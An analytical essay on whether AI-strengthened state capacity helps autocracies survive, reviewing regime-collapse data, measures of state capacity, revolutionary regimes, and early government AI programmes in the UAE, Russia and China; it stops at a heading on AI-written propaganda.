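# Does AI-enhanced state capacity entrench authoritarian rule and concentrate power?

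## What keeps autocracies in power, and how do they end?

An autocracy, also called a dictatorship or authoritarian regime, is a regime whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. Its rulers may be a party, a military junta, a royal family or a lone strongman. Roughly 40 percent of the world's nations are autocracies, according to *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018). Some collapse within a year or two, while others last for generations. Political scientists usually explain the difference by how well a regime governs, how it watches and punishes its opponents, and how it keeps the people who could overthrow it on its side. Artificial intelligence is relevant to all of these because governments can use it to process tax returns, recognise faces in a crowd or read messages on a scale no human staff could manage. Whether it makes autocracies last longer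 depends first on what keeps them in power without it.

### Regimes, leaders and states

A regime can outlive its leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. In Egypt, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser's Free Officers overthrew the monarchy in 1952 and founded a regime that survived the assassination of one president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981. Mass protests forced out its fourth dictator, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011, but the officer corps kept control, and the regime ended only when the officers' candidate lost the 2012 election. Autocratic rule can also outlast a regime, and the two are often confused. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced a monarchy with a clerical autocracy, with no democratic period in between, so one unbroken stretch of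 undemocratic rule, which researchers call a spell, contained two regimes.

According to Geddes and colleagues, researchers who treated a change of leader as the end of a regime underestimated how long regimes last by about half, and those who counted only transitions to democracy overestimated it by 100 percent.

State capacity is a state's ability to tax, administer and coerce, whoever controls it. It can pass from one regime to the next. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026), the historian Stephen Kotkin describes how Iran's revolutionaries dissolved the shah's secret police but kept many of its practices, its prisons and even some of its personnel for their own. AI-enhanced state capacity is the part of a state's ability that comes from using AI to gather information, make decisions, administer or enforce. People who seized the capital could use a camera network or a tax database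 as readily as the people who built it. Whether stronger states keep autocrats in power longer is an empirical question.

### Two problems of authoritarian rule

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik identifies two problems that authoritarian rulers face. The first is authoritarian control, in which a small group has to keep a much larger population from rebelling. The second is authoritarian power-sharing. No dictator rules alone, and the generals, ministers and party bosses who help him want a share of power and some assurance of keeping it. No court can enforce such a bargain, but the ruler's allies can remove him as a last resort if he breaks it, and that threat restrains him.

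Allies' threat to overthrow a ruler is weak, because they often cannot tell a routine reshuffle from the start of a power grab, and a failed coup can get them killed. A ruler who gets away with several small encroachments may become too strong for anyone to challenge. Geddes, Wright and Frantz tested one step in that process. They looked at dictators who had not yet interfered with promotions in the regular army and measured how often they began to do so in the following year. The rate was just over 5 percent for those without an armed force recruited from their own followers, and almost 10 percent for those with one. They found no such pattern for party militias or for irregular units raised to fight rebels. They interpret this to mean that the force's personal tie to the ruler matters more than the number of separate armed forces that plotters would have to win over.

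The two problems are connected because a ruler who relies on soldiers to put down the population gives those soldiers the means to replace him. Kotkin likewise describes security services as both the guarantee of a regime's survival and the greatest threat to it. Rulers respond by giving agencies overlapping jurisdictions and keeping their bodyguards outside the main chain of command, though this reduces efficiency somewhat.

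What would make an insider turn against the regime? Geddes and colleagues set the decision out as an inequality. In simplified form, an insider defects when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* < (1 − *p*) × *t* × *N* − *p* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the regime survives. *S* is what an insider can expect from the regime if it survives, and *F* is what a former insider would keep if it fell. *N* is the expected reward for having joined the opposition in time, *t* is the chance that the new regime turns out as its backers hoped, and *C* is what an insider can expect to lose by opposing a regime that survives. Promotions and money raise *S*. Informers and harsh punishment raise *C*. The *t* term matters because revolutions often disappoint the people who make them. Slightly more than half of the authoritarian breakdowns since the Second World War led to another dictatorship.

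The value of *p* depends partly on what everyone else believes, which is why authoritarian politics can reverse suddenly. While a regime looks secure, people who detest it see little point in risking punishment by saying so. They hide their views, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. A protest that the police fail to disperse lowers everyone's estimate of *p*. A few more people then speak out or defect, which lowers it again. Ordinary citizens make a similar calculation to insiders, except that few of them can hope for office under either regime.

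### Three pillars

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) starts from how regimes meet threats, rather than from the threats themselves, as Svolik does. Its three pillars are legitimation, repression and co-optation. Gerschewski's later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, matches each pillar to a source of danger: regimes legitimate their rule to ordinary citizens, repress the opposition so that it cannot organise, and co-opt potential rivals within the elite.

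Good government is a form of legitimation. A regime has performance legitimacy when people accept it because it delivers growth, order or services, and this works alongside appeals to nation, religion or ideology. Scholars disagree about how much performance legitimacy matters. Kotkin rejects the idea of a social contract in which people give up freedom for rising incomes. He argues that autocrats welcome growth but can survive without it as long as they can pay their security forces, and that regimes do not resign because they fail to deliver. Geddes and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about Africa, hold that mass movements against dictators most often arise when economic misfortune or policy failure interrupts benefits and everyday services.

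An older statistical result seems to favour Kotkin. *Democracy and Development* (2000), by Adam Przeworski and co-authors, concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But the book counted successive dictatorships in a country as one continuous period, so it missed cases where a dictatorship fell in a crisis and a new one replaced it. As Geddes and colleagues point out, its result shows only that crises fail to bring democracy. This is a strong objection. Kotkin may well be right that no contract exists, but a slump can still be dangerous because it leaves the ruler with less to hand out.

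Surveillance is mainly a tool of repression, but it helps a dictator with both of Svolik's problems, controlling the public and managing the elite. Police who cannot tell who the regime's opponents are must either leave them alone or punish whole groups, which makes new enemies. Identifying opponents allows targeted repression, meaning coercion aimed at particular people. Geddes and colleagues write that internal security services also spend much of their effort on party officials, officers and senior civil servants, and that a dictator who gains personal control of such a service has a large advantage over his inner circle.

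Co-optation ties people to the regime with jobs, money, offices or public goods, and it can extend beyond the elite. Where the state is the main employer and controls housing, school places and exit visas, families who dislike the government will still volunteer for its campaigns. Kotkin thinks this hold over daily life can in some ways do more for a regime than its police, and that it requires no advanced technology.

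### How regimes end

The standard record of autocratic collapse is the dataset that Geddes, Wright and Frantz published in 2014. It covers 280 autocratic regimes in independent countries with more than a million inhabitants from 1946 to 2010. In the dataset, a regime begins when someone takes power undemocratically, when an elected government rigs the rules against its competitors, or when the military bars popular parties or dictates important policies. It ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force replaces it with a different regime, or when the ruling group itself changes the rules about who may lead. Some cases require judgement. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same inner circle counts as a change of leader, while a coup that brings a different ethnic group to power can count as a change of regime.

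The dataset sorts regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security services. A ruling party controls them in dominant-party regimes, the officer corps as an institution in military regimes, and a royal family in monarchies. In personalist regimes, control lies with one man, military or civilian, whom neither party nor army can restrain. The dataset also includes hybrids and a few rarer types. Personalist regimes are the largest group, with 100 of the 280 regimes in *all_gwf_periods*, a version of the data prepared for statistical software.

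The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military and personalist regimes, while monarchies and dominant-party regimes lasted far longer. In the chapter *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes and colleagues find that concentrating power in one person lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens that of party-led ones. Personalist rulers also have the most reason to try to stay in office. Of those who lost office, 69 percent went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

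By the end of 2010, 223 of the 280 regimes had ended. Geddes and colleagues give the share that went by each route:

| Route | Share of endings | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 35% | A few officers whose subordinates obey orders |
| Election | 26% | Votes from a large part of the adult population |
| Popular uprising | 17% | Large crowds, mostly unarmed, for days or months |
| Insurgency | 8% | Fighters whom someone must arm, train and feed |
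| Rule change by insiders | 8% | A decision within the ruling group |
| Foreign imposition | 4% | Outside force |
| Dissolution of the state | 2% | Merger, break-up or loss of control over territory |

A quarter of autocracies ended through elections. In some cases, the ruling party lost a semi-competitive election it had expected to win. In others, rulers, usually military ones, held a fair election after agreeing to give up power. In most of the collapses (125 of 223), nobody died in the events that ended the regime. In 28, more than a thousand people died.

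Insiders account for a larger share of removals when we count leaders instead of regimes. Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, which leaves out those who died of natural causes or stepped down under the rules. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings accounted for 32, public pressure to democratise for 30, assassins for 20 and foreign intervention for 16. Svolik's coup share is about twice the share in the table, partly because many coups replace the dictator but leave the regime in place, and partly because his count excludes elections.

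The ways autocrats lose power have changed over time. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2014) extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted every kind of exit. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of the autocrats who lost office fell to coups, but in the last decade of the series fewer than a tenth did. Revolts rose from 4 percent of exits to 12 percent after the Cold War. The data end before the run of coups in West Africa and the Sahel that began in Mali in 2020, so the decline in coups may be less lasting than it looked, and rulers in the 2020s have to guard against both coups and revolts.

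### The yearly risk

Researchers compare regimes of different ages using the hazard rate, the chance that a regime still in power ends in a given year. If the hazard is a constant 5 percent, the expected life of a regime is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 years. Half of such regimes would end within 14 years, but the average is higher because a minority last much longer. The dataset has a similar rate, with 223 endings in 4,587 country-years, or a little under 5 percent a year.

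Regimes vary widely around this average. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly risk of collapse at about 2 percent for monarchies and 13 percent for military regimes. Cutting that risk by one percentage point would add less than a year to the expected life of a typical military regime, but fifty years to that of a monarchy. The same reduction in risk therefore adds the most years to regimes that were already secure.

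A regime's total risk of falling is the sum of its risks from each route. If the total is 5 percent a year, popular uprisings account for about 0.85 percentage points, based on the shares in the table. Eliminating that risk would raise the regime's expected life from 20 years to about 24, but a 50 percent increase in the risk of a coup would cancel the gain.

Such trade-offs are plausible because the routes affect one another. Opponents choose the one with the best odds. Between 1946 and 2010, dictatorships that let opposition parties compete in elections faced coup attempts at a rate of 9.6 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for those that did not. Geddes and colleagues take this as a sign that some would-be plotters preferred to campaign. Pressure through one route can also make another more likely. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, cites Djuve and Knutsen's finding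 that mass protest raises the yearly chance of a regime change steered by incumbents from under 2 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

AI entrenches a regime only if it reduces the risk from at least one of these routes by more than it adds to the risk from the others. A monitoring system that keeps crowds from gathering lowers the risk of an uprising. But if it also gives the head of the security service a file on every general and minister, it may raise the risk of a coup by at least as much.

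## Do autocracies with stronger states last longer?

Rulers built tax offices, registries and police forces long before computers, so researchers can already compare autocracies with strong states to autocracies with weak ones. The results are mixed. Autocrats with strong states tend to stay in office longer, but their regimes seem more likely to be replaced by democracies, and many of the longest-lived autocracies of the past century began with almost no state.

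### Measuring the strength of a state

Researchers cannot observe state capacity directly, so they infer it from statistical indicators. Hanson and Sigman explain in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) that each of these indicators is open to dispute.

A popular measure of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of GDP. A government that cannot find its citizens or check what they earn cannot tax them much. But a strong state may choose low taxes. The kind of tax also matters, because a few customs officers at a port can collect duties on trade, while an income tax requires records on millions of people.

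Many researchers measure the quality of a bureaucracy with scores from Political Risk Services, a firm that rates countries. When its analysts try to judge how a civil service recruits and trains its staff, they may instead be reacting to a healthy economy. If so, a study that links good bureaucracies to long-lived regimes may have picked up the effect of economic growth.

The number of soldiers and police is an even worse measure of state strength. Weak rulers often expand their forces because they are weak, and some countries keep order with few troops.

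Hanson and Sigman treat each statistic as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity, and estimate that quantity from 21 statistics at once for the years 1960 to 2015. Some of the ingredients track the resulting index far better than others:

| Indicator | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Quality of the national statistical system | 0.83 |
| Bureaucratic quality (expert rating) | 0.81 |
| Military spending per head | 0.70 |
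| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Soldiers per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |

The index passes some practical checks. Hanson and Sigman compared it with the results of an earlier experiment, in which economists mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for them to be returned. After adjusting for differences in income, countries that scored one point higher on the index (about one standard deviation) returned 21 percentage points more of the letters and did so 69 days sooner.

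However, the index cannot show which part of the state matters. When Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate separate scores for taxing, coercing and administering, their model did not produce stable estimates. States that do one of these well usually do the others well, since tax collectors need enforcement and soldiers need pay. The index also correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head, which makes it hard to distinguish a strong state from a rich one.

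Scholars often infer state capacity from results, such as vaccination rates or low crime, but these also depend on what a government wants to do. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor and colleagues, 2020) instead measures a resource, information capacity. Its index records whether a state has a statistical agency, a civil register and a population register, and whether it can run a census and publish a statistical yearbook. This is the existing measure closest to what AI would improve.

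### What a strong state does for an autocrat

Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, call state power "the most powerful weapon in the authoritarian arsenal". They describe how rulers can use it to coerce rivals, raise the revenue that pays for everything else, register citizens so that officials know who they are and where to find them, and make people dependent on the state. Albertus, Fenner and Slater (2018), in *Coercive Distribution*, focus on dependence and argue that authoritarian regimes often hand out benefits on their own initiative, to undercut rival elites and tie ordinary people to the state.

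These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show how large it is. In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Andersson and Teorell (2025) looked for one in 47 autocracies between 1800 and 2012. They found that autocrats with stronger states stayed in office longer, but their regimes were more likely to become democracies. They argue that a strong state makes it harder to remove a ruler by force, so rivals within the elite give up on coups and support a peaceful move to democracy instead. Similarly, in Geddes and colleagues' data, dictatorships that let opposition parties compete in elections faced fewer coup attempts.

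The finding counts against the simple claim that state capacity entrenches autocracy, but it does not show whether capacity raises or lowers a regime's total risk of ending. Many dictatorships are replaced by another dictatorship, and a stronger state could prevent enough of those replacements to outweigh the extra transitions to democracy.

Hanson (2018), in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*, doubts that state capacity has a single effect on how long autocracies last, because a capable state helps a regime only if the regime controls it. Hanson classes South Korea from 1963 to 1987 as a weak regime with a capable state, and Indonesia from 1965 to 1998 as a strong regime with a weak state. The Indonesian regime lasted nine years longer. Malaysia had both a strong regime and a capable state from 1957 to 2008, and Haiti had neither from 1990 to 2006.

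The kind of capacity a ruler needs also depends on how he plans to stay in power. A ruler who wants to win elections by governing well needs a professional civil service, while one who relies on fraud and beatings needs police and money. Professional officials may get in his way because they follow rules. Hanson notes that a corrupt administration can serve such a ruler well, as long as graft keeps the hierarchy together.

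The clearest evidence on whether administrative or coercive capacity matters more to autocracies' survival concerns elections, which can strengthen a ruler or bring him down. *The Power to Control* (Seeberg 2015) examined how state capacity changed the effect of elections in authoritarian regimes between 1960 and 2006. Elections were associated with stability where the state collected a lot of tax, a proxy for administrative capacity, and with breakdown where it collected little. Military spending and troop numbers, the proxies for coercive capacity, made no detectable difference.

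That evidence favours administrative over coercive capacity only slightly. Troop numbers are among the worst measures of capacity, so a study that relies on them could easily miss an effect of coercion. Hanson also cites evidence that coups are less likely where states have more coercive and extractive capacity.

The evidence that good administration helps a regime survive is stronger for democracies. In *State First* (2020), David Andersen and Jonathan Doucette used data from 1789 to 2015 and found that good bureaucracies help democracies survive, while broader state capacity has no robust effect. V-Dem likewise describes administrative capacity as one of the most robust predictors of democratic survival. But these findings may not carry over to autocracies. An impartial civil service helps a democracy partly by protecting the losers of an election from the winners, and most autocrats do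 not want that protection.

### Growth, crisis and public services

A capable state might also keep a regime in power by making the country richer. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) estimated how much growth helps a regime survive, using data on 355 autocracies since 1900, of which 300 had broken down. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a regime's risk of ending.

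In the version of their model that allows for income, population, oil and gas, and whether the regime came from a revolution, the coefficient on growth is −2.07. The unit is almost certainly a proportion, so that 0.05 means 5 percent. Otherwise one extra percentage point of growth would cut the risk of breakdown by 87 percent. On this reading, if an economy shrinks by 5 percent when it would have grown by 5 percent, the risk rises by a factor of

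exp(2.07 × 0.10) ≈ 1.23

A regime with a yearly risk of 5 percent would face a little over 6 percent. The equivalent calculation for coup attempts gives a rise of about 15 percent. The estimates are fairly fragile. When Lachapelle and colleagues dropped cases with missing data instead of estimating the missing values, the effect of growth shrank, and in some versions it was indistinguishable from zero. Causation may also run the other way, because investors leave when a government looks likely to fall.

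Even if the larger estimate is right, faster growth would prolong an autocracy only slightly. If AI permanently added two percentage points to its annual growth, a 5 percent yearly risk of the regime ending would fall to about 4.8 percent, and its expected life would rise from 20 years to a little under 21.

There is less evidence on public services. *How state capacity facilitates social equality in authoritarian regimes* (2024) presents regressions linking state capacity to more equal health care and education, but it does not show whether receiving these services keeps people loyal. Geddes and colleagues observe that mass movements often follow an interruption in services, which suggests that people may punish a regime for taking benefits away more readily than they reward it for providing them.

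Economic success may also threaten an autocracy later. According to modernization theory, development creates an educated urban middle class that eventually demands a say in government. South Korea is a standard example. Its military-backed rulers expanded schools and industry, and in 1987 students and office workers protested in the streets to demand free elections.

Critics reply that South Korea is not typical. Przeworski and his co-authors argued in *Democracy and Development* that wealth helps democracies survive but does little to create them. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman reviewed democratization since 1800 and concluded that in more than two-thirds of cases, incumbents trying to prevent democracy lost control through their own errors. He found that neither elite foresight nor the rise of new classes explained most transitions.

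Modernization theory could still be partly right despite Treisman's finding, because he also says that the errors triggered existing factors, and an educated middle class could be one of them. A ruler who calls an election he expects to win takes a greater risk in a country with many graduates and newspapers than in one with few.

Lachapelle and colleagues find little sign that richer autocracies break down more often, and some of their estimates suggest the reverse. But they count every way a regime can end as the same outcome. If wealth or a strong state made coups rarer and democratization more common, the two effects could cancel out.

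### Weak states that became durable regimes

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, argue that the Soviet regime survived the German invasion of June 1941 because of how it had come to power a generation earlier. Nobody overthrew Joseph Stalin, even though he had ignored repeated warnings, purged his officers and ordered his border fortifications dismantled, and his army fell apart in the first weeks.

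They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the old state collapses and the victors rapidly transform society. They count 20 regimes that began this way since 1900, including those of Mexico, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. Of these regimes, 71 percent survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies.

Most of the revolutionary governments started out weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities. Iran's revolutionaries had an untrained militia in 1979, and Fidel Castro governed Cuba for six years without a ruling party. These governments differed from others by attacking powerful interests straight away, seizing property or trying to export their revolution, which provoked violent resistance. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to civil or foreign war.

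Revolutionary regimes that survived war came out of it stronger. Members of the elite stuck together because defecting looked like treason. The old army had gone, so the revolutionaries built a new one from their own fighters. They also destroyed the organisations that might have led an opposition. Cuba's Communist leadership suffered no defections when the economy collapsed after Soviet aid ended. In Zambia, where the ruling party had no such history, an economic crisis and protests set off a wave of defections that ended its rule in 1991.

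In Levitsky and Way's account, the events that made a regime durable also largely produced its strong state. They would trace both the Soviet secret police and the regime's survival until 1991 to the civil war. A researcher who measured the strength of the Soviet state in 1950 might instead conclude that its tax offices and secret police had preserved the regime.

In the same model that gave the growth estimate, Lachapelle and colleagues found that revolutionary regimes had about a quarter of the breakdown risk of other autocracies. With only 20 revolutions to study, a few long-lived regimes could account for this result, so they removed the six longest-lived: Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria. The remaining revolutionary regimes still had about half the risk of other autocracies. But when they also controlled for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a strongman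 ruled, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Both steps make the test harsher than necessary. Removing the longest survivors makes any group look less durable. Revolutions often create ruling parties, so comparing revolutionary regimes only with other party regimes hides part of a revolution's effect.

War might also have eliminated weak regimes without strengthening the rest. Revolutionary governments in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan all fell within about five years. The Finnish and Hungarian ones fell too soon to enter the main dataset, but when Lachapelle and colleagues added them, revolutionary regimes still had only about a third of other regimes' risk of collapse. It is harder to show that war strengthened the survivors. Levitsky and Way say that revolutionaries who compromised to avoid a violent backlash built less stable regimes. One of their examples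 is Algeria, whose regime has nonetheless held power since 1962.

If war helped these regimes last, it does not seem to have done so mainly by enlarging their armies. Lachapelle and colleagues compared six countries that had revolutions with weighted averages of similar countries that did not, and only Cuba's army clearly outgrew its comparison group. The comparisons for China and Cambodia are weak evidence because the averages matched those countries poorly even before the revolution. If revolutionary regimes last because of coercion, the loyalty of the forces probably matters more than their size.

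*Survival Through Strength* (2020) argues that well-organised ruling parties help regimes survive by holding elites together and keeping control of local politics. But Levitsky and Way point out that many such parties started weak and grew stronger as the regime consolidated and built its state, and that some party-based regimes collapsed quickly, such as Pakistan's in 1958 and Ghana's in 1966. *Party Origins, Party Infrastructural Strength, and Governance Outcomes* (Zeng, 2024) argues that a strong grassroots organisation improves government only where the party rose through a movement that overthrew the old system. A ruler who copies the organisation without that history may benefit much less from it.

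### From tax offices to software

Predictions about AI depend heavily on why strong states and long-lasting autocracies go together, which is uncertain. A strong state may keep a regime in power, but a regime that stays in power also has more time to build a strong state, and a violent founding can produce both a strong state and a lasting regime.

Suppose, for illustration, that one group of autocracies has a 5 percent yearly risk of breakdown, and a second group, one point higher on the Hanson and Sigman index, has a 4 percent risk. If capacity caused the whole difference, AI that raised a state's score by one point would extend its regime's expected life from 20 years to 25. If violent origins accounted for half the difference, the gain would be about two years, and if they accounted for all of it, there would be no gain.

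A simple comparison can also make coercion look less useful than it is. Rulers who feel threatened spend more on soldiers and police, so coercive capacity tends to be high in regimes that are already in danger. Comparisons of AI purchases will have the same problem if frightened governments buy the most surveillance.

Strong states also tend to adopt new technology first. Hanson and Sigman found that, after allowing for income, a country one point higher on their index of state capacity scored 0.11 higher on a United Nations measure of digital government that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who compares autocracies that use a lot of digital technology with those that use little may therefore be partly comparing strong states with weak ones.

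Past technology offers some reason to expect slow change. Between 1975 and 2015, governments acquired databases, mobile phones and the internet. Capacity rose in most countries, but the states that scored high at the start mostly scored high at the end. Iraq, Syria and Libya, where war wrecked the state, had some of the largest declines. Technology that every government can buy may raise capacity almost everywhere without lifting weak states to the level of strong ones.

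Better software should help most with registering citizens and raising revenue, two of Slater and Fenner's four mechanisms, because both depend on records. The evidence on tax offices and registries is therefore a reasonable guide to what AI could do for a state whose officials already carry out orders, but a much poorer guide where they do not. A ruler can buy a camera network in a year or two, but the same officers will receive its alerts, and they will have the same reasons as before to obey him or to wait and see who wins.

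Rulers have found it hard to impose that kind of loyalty. Vietnam's military command was in effect a branch of the party leadership because Communist guerrillas had founded the army. Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, met strong resistance when he tried to put party cells and political commissars into an army that his party had not created. Soldiers overthrew him in 1966.

All of this evidence comes from states that had to act through people. The findings about armies and parties should still apply if AI only informs officials. But if AI does the officials' work, a ruler may need less of the loyalty that revolutionary regimes spent decades building, and the historical record becomes a less reliable guide.

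## Can AI make an autocracy govern better and look better?

People may accept an autocracy because it governs well, or because they believe it does. AI could help rulers govern better and persuade people that they govern well. Several governments have announced large plans to automate administration, but by late 2026 they had published few results. Researchers know more about persuasion, although most of their experiments tested people in democracies.

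### Half a government in two years

The boldest promise comes from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, whose prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in April 2026 that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the system.

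The first products were more modest. In May the government launched four agents, which Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes mostly as aids to staff. One supports procurement teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for customer service workers, and one helps technicians with IT faults. In June, according to Middle East AI News, 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own agents.

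*UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the full strategy that the cabinet then approved. The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time its operations take, and improve the "quality and accuracy" of its work by 90 percent. A public assistant called Mira, which takes typed or spoken requests, is due to start in March 2027 and cover every government service by the end of that year.

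These are all targets, and some would be hard to check. A 90 percent improvement in accuracy means little without a starting figure. "Half of government" is also vague, because a ministry could count a service as transformed once an agent drafts the letters its clerks send, or only once the agent makes the decision. Ministers whose ratings depend on speed have a reason to prefer the looser definition. The deadline may also have moved. Khalil (2026) reported in the newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* that in October the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, promised to transform half of federal services within the *coming* two years, which, taken literally, adds six months.

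The best sign of real use comes from the state oil company, ADNOC. Its chief executive told officials in May that it ran more than 115 agents in its corporate services, and that employees had built another 3,000 models that were in active use. But these figures don't show whether the work has improved.

### Half of Russia's officials

In April 2025 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, told a Moscow technology forum that AI could certainly replace half of public servants, "possibly even more", though he excluded doctors and teachers. This is Russia's best-known claim about AI in government, but it was never a plan. *AI can replace half of Russia's civil servants* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster RT, puts the number of public servants at over 3 million, including those in security and social services.

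Other Russian officials have been more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (www1.ru, 2025) reported that when Shadaev's ministry proposed an AI experiment in the civil service that summer, the government stressed that AI would simplify people's work, not replace them, and set no dates. The labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, said that 7.5 percent of work functions could pass to AI, but that he did not mean job cuts. In October 2026, eighteen months after Shadaev's remark, the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, told Life.ru in *AI Is Already at Work in the Finance Ministry* (2026) that adoption was slower than he would like. He thought it was now possible to talk about a smaller public sector. A week later, a deputy speaker of parliament, Vladislav Davankov, proposed cutting the number of officials by a third, according to Ananyeva (2026) on the state news site Vesti.

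Russia's central government office tested Russian-made AI services in June 2026. In October, Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of the office, told CNews (2026) that the services had raised its efficiency by a double-digit percentage, though he was assessing his own office. Sukhorukov (2026) reported in the magazine *Profile* that a national AI assistant for public services was still a prototype.

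### Measured effects on services, tax and corruption

Grigorenko has also praised the Russian region of Tatarstan, where an AI system monitors roads, cleanliness and housing. According to Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development (2025), crews clear snow from the streets 50 percent faster, and the system finds road defects in an hour instead of two days. The faster detection is plausible, because cameras can cover more road than inspectors can, but the faster snow clearing could equally be due to lighter snowfall or more ploughs.

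The strongest evidence from an autocracy concerns ordinary software. Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen's *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (2022) reports a randomised experiment in Tajikistan that gave some firms training and practical help to file their tax returns online instead of handing them to an official, and gave others no help. Online filing cut the time firms spent on taxes by about 40 percent, but on average it did not change how much they paid in tax or bribes.

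The average combined two opposite effects. Firms that had probably been evading tax paid about twice as much as before, apparently because they could no longer make deals with an inspector. Firms that had probably been honest paid less tax and fewer bribes, which suggests that inspectors had been extracting too much from them. So the system made taxation fairer without bringing in more money. A regime might gain some goodwill from honest firms this way, but it would also take income from inspectors, whose cooperation it needs.

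China's experience with an AI system called Zero Trust shows how officials may respond to such a loss. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) recounts that the system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The number of flagged officials shows that the system could find suspicious patterns, but not that corruption fell.

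### Jobs and incomes

AI could also damage a regime's record. If employers use it to lay off workers faster than it raises incomes, many families become poorer, and they have reason to blame the state if it promotes the technology.

Economic growth can hide a fall in total wages. Suppose AI eliminates 10 percent of jobs and raises the pay of everyone who keeps one by 5 percent. Total wages fall by 5.5 percent (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945), but if profits rise by more than wages fall, the economy still grows. The weak historical link between growth and regime survival comes from economies where growth usually raised employment too, so it may be a poor guide to growth that eliminates jobs. A government could tax the profits to compensate dismissed workers, but they lose their pay at once, and compensation takes time to arrange.

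Russia's largest bank, the state-controlled Sberbank, is an early example. Its head, German Gref, said in February 2026 that it had cut a fifth of its staff the year before, and www1.ru (2026) reports that an AI system helped pick the employees whose work the bank considered useless. Gref called the cuts "a shock" inside the company. The bank then paused them, although he said they would have to continue.

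The harm from such cuts depends on whether other employers are hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Labor in Russia* (2025), published by a network of labour research institutes from the BRICS group of emerging economies, reports that Russia has had a severe labour shortage since 2023 and very low unemployment. Davankov relies on this shortage when he argues that dismissed officials would move to private firms and earn more. Cutting half of Russia's 3 million public servants would affect 1.5 million people, about 2 percent of a labour force of roughly 76 million. Employers could probably hire many of them over several years during a labour shortage, but in a recession the same cuts could nearly double unemployment.

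In the Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population, and most of them need a job to keep their residence permit. The government can therefore let much of the job losses from automation in private firms fall on people who will leave. Automating its own offices would affect citizens more, because they depend heavily on state employment. The promise to train 80,000 federal employees suggests that the government knows this.

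### Ruling by appearing competent

In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern dictators survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent. Such a ruler holds elections and tolerates a few critical newspapers. He uses little violence and tries to hide it, since open brutality would suggest he has no better way to stay in power. An informed elite of journalists, professionals and businesspeople can see how well he really governs. He must censor these people or bribe them to keep quiet, while state media praise him to everyone else.

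In their later book, *Spin Dictators* (2022), Guriev and Treisman found that about 13 percent of dictators who took power in the 1970s fit this pattern, compared with about 53 percent of those who took power in the 2000s.

An example with invented numbers shows how the strategy works and where it stops working. Citizens think a new ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent ruler has an 80 percent chance of producing a good year, and an incompetent one has a 40 percent chance. After a year, citizens keep the ruler only if they think he is more than 55 percent likely to be competent.

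| What state media do | Belief after a good report | Chance that an incompetent ruler survives |
|---|---|---|
| Report every year honestly | 67% | 40% |
| Present half of bad years as good | 56% | 70% |
| Present every bad year as good | 50% | 0% |

With honest media, a good year raises citizens' belief that the ruler is competent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. If the media conceal half of the bad years, citizens who know this discount good news but still believe it just enough to keep him. If the media conceal all of them, good news carries no information, and citizens' belief stays at the original 50 percent.

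AI makes flattering reports and censorship cheaper, which helps a ruler in the middle row. But it may also push him towards the bottom row if people start to assume that software wrote all the praise. Real citizens are less careful than those in the example, so the effect in practice depends on how much AI-written material sways them.

### Experiments on AI-written propaganda

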